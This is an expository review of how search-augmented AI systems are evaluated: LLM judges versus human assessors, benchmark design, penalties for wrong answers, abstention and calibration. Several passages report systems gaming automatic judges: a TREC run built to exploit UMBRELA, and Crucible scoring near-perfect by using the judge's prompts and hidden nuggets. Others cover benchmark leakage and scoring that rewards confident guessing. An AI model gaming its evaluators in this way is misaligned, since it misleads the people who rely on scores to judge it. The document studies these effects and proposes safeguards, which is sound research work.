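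GPT-OSS 120B gave a higher support score than the human assessors to every run they had scored, but the difference varied. The assessors gave lg_nt_q4d12l3_c 0.48 and the model gave it 0.79, and its rank rose from 17th to sixth. For grilllab-gpt45-gen, the scores were 0.31 and 0.35. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's scores would therefore not reproduce the assessors' scores.

GPT-4.1 was also lenient when matching nuggets. It scored all 20 runs that assessors matched by hand higher than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 instead of 0.25. In 2024, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors on the same kind of task, so adjusting the 2025 scores upwards based on the 2024 results would have made them less accurate.

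The track also invited groups to submit relevance labels on a scale from 0 to 4. The best sets matched the assessors' labels on only 30% to 34% of passages, with kappas between 0.00 and 0.21. One set matched on 32% and had a kappa of 0.01, so it did no better than random labels with the same frequencies. Exact matches are difficult with five grades, and the organisers instructed models to lower a grade for irrelevant material, a rule missing from their description of the assessors' scale. Even so, when the organisers ranked retrieval runs using combined labels from several models, the top two runs were the same as in the human ranking.

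### Tests of judges in 2026

In studies from 2026, agreement between language model judges and human raters ranges from almost none beyond chance to very close. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a small campus assistant's answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores for how well the retrieved text supported the answers were almost the same (1.67 for the model and 1.63 for people), but kappa was only 0.40 because they often scored the same answer differently. For correctness, kappa was 0.14, and the model tended to give higher scores than people did.

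By contrast, the judge in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) had a kappa of 0.82 with an expert's labels for citations in Chinese legal reports. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 on five classification tasks for GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model than GPT-5.4. These kappas may be high partly because the human labels were the majority vote of three people, which removes some individual mistakes. The comparison shows that using a recent model doesn't guarantee close agreement, but not that the older model is a better judge, because the tasks also differ in how clearly their labels can be defined.

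Two tests of model judges found errors in opposite directions. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a model judge with researchers who checked whether cited sources supported every part of a claim. The model agreed with the researchers on 69% of claims, and in 85% of the disagreements it accepted a claim that they did not. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast matched the human labels on 80% to 95% of claims in that study. However, the researchers chose samples in which Gemini had accepted half the claims and rejected half, so agreement could be higher or lower on the mix of claims that a search system normally produces.

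### Should models replace assessors?

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the 2024 relevance results that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judging for ranking runs. They also tested two ways of combining UMBRELA with human judging. In one, assessors judged only the passages that UMBRELA had not graded 0, which cut their work by about 40%. In the other, they corrected UMBRELA's grades. Neither method produced rankings noticeably closer to the fully manual ones than UMBRELA's own, so the researchers concluded that the human effort added little. However, the three sets of human judgments covered different topics, which makes small differences hard to detect.

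Judging more topics is an advantage because the choice of topics has a large effect on scores. If UMBRELA judges 301 topics and people judge 27, the random variation due to topics is about 3.3 times smaller (√(301/27)) for UMBRELA. But adding topics does not correct for leniency that affects every topic, so a large automatic evaluation can give a score that is very precise but wrong.

Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of the 2024 UMBRELA study, has argued against using language models to make relevance judgments because "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem". A judge that predicts which passages are relevant could also be used as a search system. If its predictions are also the answer key, the judge will get a perfect score by definition, and a better system will lose points wherever it corrects one of the judge's mistakes.

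Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argue in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* that only people can set the standard for whether a result is useful, because search systems exist to help people. In 2023, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* also warned against abandoning human judgment, despite finding a tau of 0.86, and set out a range of ways for people and models to share the work.

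Clarke and Dietz also point out that UMBRELA and the assessors agreed least about the best systems. Tau between their rankings was 0.51 for the top 20 systems, and the system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the assessors' ranking. Researchers usually build a new system to beat the best existing ones, so they most need the judge to be accurate when it compares top systems. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since there were only 27 topics and the best systems had similar scores. A second human assessor might also have ranked them differently.

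### When a system uses its own judge

Circularity is the bias that arises when a system is built with the same model, prompts or criteria that score it. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts any page that mentions the Fenwell footbridge and a year, including a page about its repainting in 1952. A system that uses this judge to choose sources may choose that page, and the judge will then mark the choice as correct, so the score won't reveal the mistake. Ordinary disagreement between assessors is less harmful because it seldom favours one system so consistently.

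A team that included Clarke tested this at TREC 2024 with a run designed to exploit the automatic scoring. The team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare them. The resulting run ranked fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under the human assessors. Using a judge inside a system can also produce real improvements. When the same team used a language model to re-order the track's baseline run, that run's rank under the assessors rose from ninth to fourth.

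To simulate every system doing this, Clarke and Dietz then re-ordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them again. For the top 60 systems, tau between automatic and human rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. (The often-quoted starting figure of 0.89 is for all 75 systems.) After re-ordering, tau was 0.38 for the top ten systems and −0.40 for the top five, where seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order in the two rankings.

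Circularity caused only part of that disagreement at the top. Agreement on the top 20 systems was already weak, with a tau of 0.51, and circularity lowered it to 0.44. The effect on scores was much clearer. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors' grades. Most re-ordered systems did improve according to the assessors, but the automatic scores greatly exaggerated their quality. The simulation is a worst case, because the systems were re-ordered using the same labels that later scored them.

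### Knowing the questions in advance

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in written answers. They built Crucible, a system that writes its own nuggets, finds passages that contain them, and turns those passages into a cited report. The judge was AutoARGUE, which uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to check reports for nuggets and support. Crucible used the same model. The tests covered 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC task, with nuggets that people had written without help from a language model.

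The researchers first had Crucible filter its sentences with the judge's own prompts before submitting them. Removing sentences whose citations failed the judge's support check raised the support score by 18% to 20%. Removing sentences that failed the judge's nugget check made reports denser in relevant facts but usually lowered the share of all nuggets they covered, because filtering can only delete text.

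Next the researchers replaced Crucible's nuggets with the human ones that the judge would look for. The share of nuggets covered rose by 44% to 59%. When Crucible was also given the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures: nugget coverage, nugget density, the share of relevant sentences and citation support. The researchers don't regard these scores as a real achievement. They read a report from the basic system and one on the same topic from the version with inside knowledge, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts.

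Full access to the human nuggets is an extreme case, but a system might guess some of them. Without seeing the human list, Crucible wrote a nugget asking how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, and the list contained the same question. Guessing is probably easier when a language model drafts the official nuggets, as in AutoNuggetizer.

Results from TREC in 2025 suggest how much such a judge might miss. Dietz and colleagues submitted several versions of their system to three tracks. In the RAGTIME track, which used AutoARGUE, filtering citations raised support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the track on retrieval-augmented generation, where people judged support, precision for the team's versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks and documents differed, so these figures don't measure the judge's error directly. But the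 filtered versions' scores in RAGTIME were too close together to show which version was best.

### Safeguards

Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the nuggets hidden, using several prompts, and scoring with a model that developers did not use. They also favour blind evaluation on shared platforms, where researchers can test systems without seeing the answer key. TREC's Auto-Judge track does this on the TIRA platform. Hiding the answer key makes it harder to tune a system to the test, but also harder for outsiders to check the key for mistakes.

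Switching to a different judge model helps less if both models make the same errors. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o come from different companies, yet they agreed with each other on the disputed support labels far more than either agreed with the assessors. A second model judge is therefore not an independent check on the first.

Another approach is to send human assessors only the cases where the model's confidence is low. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method that estimates this confidence from a small set of human grades. This saves labour, but it won't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. The same paper notes that a language model can be misled into labelling an irrelevant document as perfectly relevant, so a person might never check a page written to mislead the model.

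Testers can catch these errors and correct the judge's scores by having people label a random sample of the output. Each system needs its own sample because a judge can be more lenient with some systems than others, as GPT-OSS 120B was in 2025. If people label about 385 randomly chosen citations from one system, the share they find supported will usually be within five percentage points of what they would find by checking all of them. The sample must be larger if many of the citations come from the same few answers. A second person should also label part of the sample, since the 2024 study found that trained assessors sometimes miss evidence that is plainly in the passage.

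## Benchmarks that score correct answers, errors and abstentions

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule. Short-answer benchmarks check whether a response matches a stored answer. Grounding benchmarks supply a document and check whether it supports the response. Both kinds usually rely on automatic judges, though comparing "1931" with a stored date is much easier than deciding whether a document supports a paragraph.

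### SimpleQA and its successors

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. According to Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, paid trainers wrote the questions, and each had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. The trainers tried each question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed.

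When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions, about 3% turned out to be faulty, often because they were ambiguous or reputable sources disagreed. Even a perfect model would therefore score only about 97%, and small differences between scores near that limit mean little.

A model labels each response by comparing it with the stored answer. If the stored date for the Fenwell footbridge were 1931, "1931" would be correct, "1913" incorrect and "I don't know" not attempted. The response "1931, though I think it may have been 1913" would also be incorrect, because even a hedged contradiction of the stored answer counts as an error. The researchers read 300 labelled responses and disagreed with two of the labels.

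The 2024 scores are outdated, but they still show how much models can differ in how often they err and abstain. GPT-4o answered 38% of questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and abstained on 35%.

*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) and *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) use the same three labels for questions tied to particular languages. Google's comparable benchmark, FACTS Parametric, is one of four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,104 questions cover topics that many users had asked about, and every answer is in Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong without searching.

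In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led FACTS Parametric with an accuracy of 76%. Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20% of questions and abstained on 11%, so it was wrong on about 69%. GPT-5 mini was right on 16% and abstained on 68%, so it was wrong on about 16%. The o4-mini model ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave about four times as many wrong answers.

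### FACTS Grounding

Google introduced the FACTS Grounding benchmark in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 1,719 examples, of which 859 are private. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request such as "summarize this document", and an instruction to use only that document.

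Judges mark each response as a whole, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. A response also fails if it avoids the request. For example, if a model is asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and says only that the company faced challenges, it gets no credit, even if the statement is true. Without this rule, a system could score well on support by saying very little.

An early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6% under the original three judges. The second version uses the same prompts with two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led this version with 74.2%. The two scores cannot be compared because the judges changed.

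The judges themselves are weak. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had labelled, and the published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Accepted, of 252 grounded responses | Accepted, of 68 ungrounded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 |

A judge that accepted every response would have matched the human labels 79% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), but it would have found no errors. If the judges had these error rates on every model, they would give an average score of about 42% to a model whose responses were never grounded and 78% to one whose responses always were, before any deduction for evasive responses. The scores are therefore better for ranking models than for estimating how often a model's responses are unsupported by the source.

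Because the test supplies the document, it involves no retrieval and no choice between sources, and it doesn't check whether the document is right.

### Questions that need a search

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions with short answers, in four groups.

| Group | Questions | How the researchers made them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that one web search would not answer |
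| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Software replaced the subject of a Wikipedia question with an indirect description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini wrote questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles |
| KG Hops | 356 | Software chained together facts from Google's Knowledge Graph |

Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so no model benefits from a better index. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in December 2025, at 84%. The scoring covers only the final answer, so citing the wrong page doesn't lower a system's score.

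BrowseComp, from 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Models search the live web, which changes constantly, and the score depends on both the model and its search engine. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* to separate the two effects, using a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the questions and answers and had it look for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and searching for missing evidence. They could fully document 830 of the questions. The rest of the collection consists of misleading pages from related Google searches.

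Because the collection was fixed, the researchers could compare keyword search with a neural retriever, which matches texts by meaning, without changing anything else. They also asked each language model how confident it was. Calibration error summarises the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, keyword search | Accuracy, neural search | Calibration error, keyword | Calibration error, neural |
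|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 35% | 69% | 55% |
| o3 | 49% | 63% | 13% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 70% | 14% | 9% |

Better retrieval more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, so a difference between two systems on the live web may come largely from their search engines. Better retrieval also made o3 more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The comparison between models may favour o3, because a question was more likely to be kept if o3 had found good evidence for it.

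These scores are from August 2025, and newer models do much better at this kind of task. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, scored 90.8% in "agentic search".

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance is above zero, so the best strategy is never to abstain.

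In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep stating falsehoods confidently in large part because benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, "I don't know" could score lower than a fairly good answer containing false statements. Developers tune their models to do well on such benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few tests for false statements can offset the effect.

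Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a system searches for a footbridge's opening date and finds nothing convincing, accuracy scoring still favours a guess over admitting that it doesn't know. The incentive is more direct when developers use a benchmark's questions in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where training rewards only a number that matches the reference answer, so a model gets nothing for declining.

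The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in public systems comes from benchmarks. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results, whereas Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument.

### The right penalty for a wrong answer

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

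p − k(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. If testers want models to answer only when p is greater than a threshold t, the expected score should be exactly zero at p = t:

t − k(1 − t) = 0, so k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3, although its text lists 2. At 90% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9.

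Two hypothetical systems, Elm and Fir, take the same 100-question test. They give identical answers to 60 questions, and 54 of those answers are right. Fir abstains on the other 40, while Elm guesses on all of them and gets six right.

| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 60, 40, 0 | 54, 6, 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 54% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 54 − 18 = 36 |

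Elm scores higher than Fir on accuracy but much lower when wrong answers are penalized, although it has no less knowledge. Elm's guesses are right 15% of the time, so Fir is better for anyone who wants an answer only if it has a higher chance than that of being correct.

The same reversal occurs in the FACTS Search results. In December 2025, o3 answered 75% of the questions correctly and about 18% incorrectly, while Claude 4.5 Opus answered 73% correctly and about 10% incorrectly. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, o3 would score about 21 points out of 100 and Claude about 44. But the test had no announced penalty, and o3 might have abstained more often if it had.

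SimpleQA has a milder correction. Its F-score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right, and simplifies to

F = 2 × right answers / (questions + attempts)

Guessing instead of abstaining raises the F-score on average if the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 0.4 therefore benefits from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score encourages some guessing and suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

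### AA-Omniscience and other tests that penalise errors

Some benchmarks already subtract points for errors. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) used effective reliability, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. An earlier measure, TREC's confidence-weighted score of 2002, rewarded systems for ranking their answers well but gave them no reason to withhold a doubtful one.

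AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, applies the same formula and multiplies the result by 100. Its penalty of 1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without search, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

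When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 had slightly more right answers. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 40 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

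Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model in the new version. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which allows an estimate of how many errors it made.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 45 |
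| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would tie at a penalty of roughly 0.5 per wrong answer, or a confidence threshold of about 35%. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for people who would accept answers with a lower chance of being correct than that, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for everyone else, at least for questions like these and without search.

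A single score can also hide a change in behaviour. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 had the same index score, although Fable 5.1 was both right more often (67.2% against 65.4%) and wrong more often.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the most prominent rankings to stop rewarding guesses, and this has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's general ranking of models.

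A model can also abstain too much. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures abstention separately on questions a model should answer and those it should not. Qwen3-8B abstained every time it should have, but it also declined to answer 36% of the questions it should have answered. A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones would not reveal this, because it treats both kinds of abstention alike.

### One threshold for every user

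Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question, the application and the users, and that matching it to likely harm is impractical. Someone checking the dose of a medicine may want an answer only if it is almost certainly right, while someone trying to recall a film title may welcome a guess that is right one time in three, because a wrong title is easy to recognise.

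On hard tests, a penalty for wrong answers can also favor models that refuse to answer. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 when AA-Omniscience launched. With a penalty of 1, it would have beaten all eight models in SimpleQA's original results, because each had more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of AA-Omniscience could reduce the penalty to 0.5. Refusing scores well on these tests largely because testers chose questions that models get wrong. The same models might score well above zero on ordinary questions.

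Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question and repeating the test at different thresholds. A well-calibrated model would answer more questions at 0.5 than at 0.9 and could do well at both, so testers would not have to agree on one value. Testers can also publish the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions, which let readers apply their own penalty for errors. However, the model might have answered differently if it had been told to answer only when 90% sure.

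Neither approach accounts for the size of an error. A date that is wrong by one year is scored the same as one that is wrong by a century.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

A search system often has to answer from passages that don't settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, even if that answer is wrong. The Gazette's article is sufficient context for the footbridge question, although the answer it supports, 1913, is wrong. The article and the council's page together are insufficient, because they contradict each other and nothing in them shows which is right.

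This definition doesn't require a stored answer, so a system could apply it while running. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 93% of 115 test cases correctly. The researchers then used it to sort the questions in three existing datasets. In one, Musique, more than half the questions came with insufficient passages.

Models from 2024 abstained less when they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some decrease is desirable, because many passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

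The models also answered correctly on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Sometimes the model could answer without the passages, and sometimes the passages supplied one missing fact or the model guessed correctly between two options. A system that always abstained when its passages were insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

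These answers are correct but unsupported, so whether they count as successes depends on what the evaluation measures. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the evidence in one test. It did not treat every definite verdict in that test as a clear error, because models can answer from memory.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 56% to 69%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54% to 48%.

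One small model, Hermes3-3B, caused most of that fall. Its abstention rate dropped from 61% to 28%, while the average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points. More worryingly, the models abstained on only 28% of ambiguous questions without search and 22% with it. Abstention improved when the search results stated that the answer was unknown or that the question's assumption was false, but the web is unlikely to contain such a page for most questions.

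Wording affects abstention too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that neither confirmed nor refuted a claim. Gemma's abstention rate was 32 points lower when the assistant had confidently stated the claim earlier in the conversation. The abstention rate of gpt-oss was 41 points higher when a user insisted on the claim. But the user also asked for confirmation, and the scoring counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention, so the increase may not be a response to pressure.

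### When sources conflict

*ConflictScore* (2026) reports a finding by Liu and colleagues (2025) that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of general factual questions, even though the questions were clear. Hou and colleagues (2024) found that the best models of the time often ignored such conflicts and answered with too much confidence.

The labels correct, incorrect and not attempted are poorly suited to questions on which sources disagree. "The council gives 1931 and the Gazette 1913" may be the most useful response to the footbridge question, but a judge whose reference answer has only one date might mark it incorrect for mentioning the other. Benchmark developers usually avoid this problem by discarding disputed questions. Annotators for FACTS Parametric, for example, were told to reject an answer if they found sources both for and against it. A high score on such a test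 is therefore weak evidence of how a system handles disagreement between sources.

### Compared with test collections

TREC's assessors drop topics with too few or too many relevant documents, while developers of the newer benchmarks remove questions that models answer easily. An error rate of 30% on FACTS Search therefore doesn't mean that 30% of ordinary searches fail. Filtering can also disadvantage particular models. SimpleQA's trainers looked for questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly, and the FACTS researchers removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. Wei and colleagues were somewhat reassured that Claude models also scored poorly on SimpleQA.

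The newer tests have far more questions than TREC's usual 50 topics, so their confidence intervals are narrower. For a system that is right 75% of the time, the 95% confidence interval on FACTS Search is about ±2 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues publish such intervals, which show that GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were effectively tied on grounding. In *Know2Guess*, the top two models' intervals overlap (0.541 to 0.600 and 0.510 to 0.569).

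Jackson and colleagues instead repeated the whole test ten times with a sample of models and found that scores varied very little. The repeats show that a model's score is stable on those questions, but they don't measure how much it would change with different ones. Allowing for the choice of questions, Claude 4.1 Opus's launch score of 4.8 has an interval of roughly 2.7 to 6.9.

Short-answer tests need questions with one valid answer, unlike TREC collections, where any number of documents can be relevant to a topic. FACTS Search therefore includes a question only if three people agreed that its answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. This rule makes scoring reliable but excludes requests for advice, comparisons and explanations, which have many good answers.

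TREC answers are less likely to go out of date because the documents are fixed. An answer that was right for a 1998 news collection is still right for that collection. Tests on the live web have to avoid facts that change, and SimpleQA accepts only questions that someone could have answered by the end of 2023. These tests therefore rarely cover recent events, which are what a model most needs to search for.

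Published benchmark questions and answers can leak into a model's training data, and a system with web access can also find them during the test. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, and introduces a new set of questions to be answered from tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. A closed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus prevents a system from looking up the published answers, but a model may still have learned them in training.

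Keeping questions private protects against both. About half of the FACTS questions are private, and the data-science platform Kaggle runs the tests. Artificial Analysis originally published only 10% of its questions. When it launched the new version in October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found that the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. Memorising the published answers had evidently not helped those models much. But the models had no search access during the test, so the comparison doesn't show how much a system with web access would gain from finding the answers online.

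## Experiments on whether answers report confidence and sources honestly

Benchmarks that check final answers can show how often a system is wrong, but not whether "probably" conveyed the right level of confidence, whether the cited page shaped the answer, or whether the system ran the search it describes. To answer those questions, researchers compare what an answer implies about the system with what the system did, or with what it does when rerun.

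### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. To measure this, testers group answers by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

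The Brier score starts from single answers. Let p be the stated confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over N answers,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a system that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 regardless of its accuracy. The table compares three imaginary systems that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly.

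| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 |

The system that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to trust, so it is less useful than the system that separates its good answers from its doubtful ones. Only the Brier score reflects this difference.

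Testers can't calculate either measure without knowing which answers are correct. They also need numbers, and search systems mostly express confidence in words.

### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared an answer's wording with the model's own consistency instead of with the truth. They took a model's answer to a question, then asked the same question 20 more times. Another model, Gemini Ultra, judged which of the new answers contradicted the original. The share that did not is the model's confidence. Gemini Ultra also rated the original answer's decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. For an answer with one claim,

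faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a system answers "The footbridge opened in 1931", and ten further samples give 1931 six times and four different years once each. Confidence is 0.6. The flat assertion has a decisiveness of 1, so

faithfulness = 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6

If readers take "probably" to mean a 70% chance, "It probably opened in 1931" scores 0.9. Too much hedging lowers the score as much as too little, so a wording that readers take as a 20% chance also scores 0.6. The calculation doesn't use the true date, so the scores would be the same if the original answer and six of the samples had given 1913.

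The study tested five models of the time from OpenAI and Google on short factual questions, without search. When asked only to answer, none of them hedged, although their answers often changed from one sample to the next. When the researchers asked for hedges, some models added them, but they often hedged answers they gave consistently and still stated inconsistent answers without hedging.

Yona and colleagues compare models by sorting answers into ten confidence bands and averaging the scores across the bands, so a model gets no advantage from having few low-confidence answers. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, which is the baseline. When not asked to hedge, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best score when models were asked to hedge was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets.

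However, a system can beat this baseline without considering its own confidence. If it wrote "there is an even chance that" before every answer, its decisiveness would always be 0.5. If its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap between the two would average 0.25, and the system would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study.

Consistency is also only a proxy for belief, as it was in the lying test by Ren and colleagues. A model may repeat an answer because it has learned a common misconception, and a model instructed to mislead may repeat the same falsehood every time and so get a perfect consistency score. Sampling settings also affect the score, since a model that always picks the most likely next word will normally give the same answer even when it has little basis for it.

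### Training models to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) turned this measure into a training method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and counted how many of the other nine were consistent with each answer. They added a hedge to each answer to match its level of consistency, then trained the model on its own hedged answers. The hedges came from research on how people interpret words for probability.

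| Consistency | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

If six of ten training samples gave 1931, each of those six would agree with five of the other nine, or 56%, and get the hedge "likely". An answer that no other sample repeated would become something like "It is impossible that the footbridge opened in 1925." That fits the scale, but a reader would take it as a firm denial. In a milder published example of this problem, the trained model was asked who directed the film *Two of Us* and replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley.

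Training raised the scores of three small open models from 0.52 or 0.53 to 0.71–0.79. Asking the untrained models to hedge raised them only to 0.55–0.59. For the largest model, the gains carried over to two other question sets, but its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. A model that always hedged with "even chance" would score 0.75, so these averages alone are weak evidence that the models learned when to hedge. The published answers range from "unlikely" to "certain", which suggests that the models learned something, but a correlation between hedges and consistency would be better evidence.

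Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead adjust the wording to match how often answers are correct. Despite its name, the method retrieves hedging phrases, not evidence about the question. It has four steps:

1. Several language models read an answer and estimate how confident it sounds. Their estimates form a distribution, because readers differ over what "probably" means.
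2. A formula fitted to earlier answers, each labelled right or wrong, corrects the average. If answers that sound 90% sure have been right 60% of the time, it moves the average towards 60%.
3. The system searches a list of hedging phrases for those that readers interpret in roughly the corrected way.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of those phrases.

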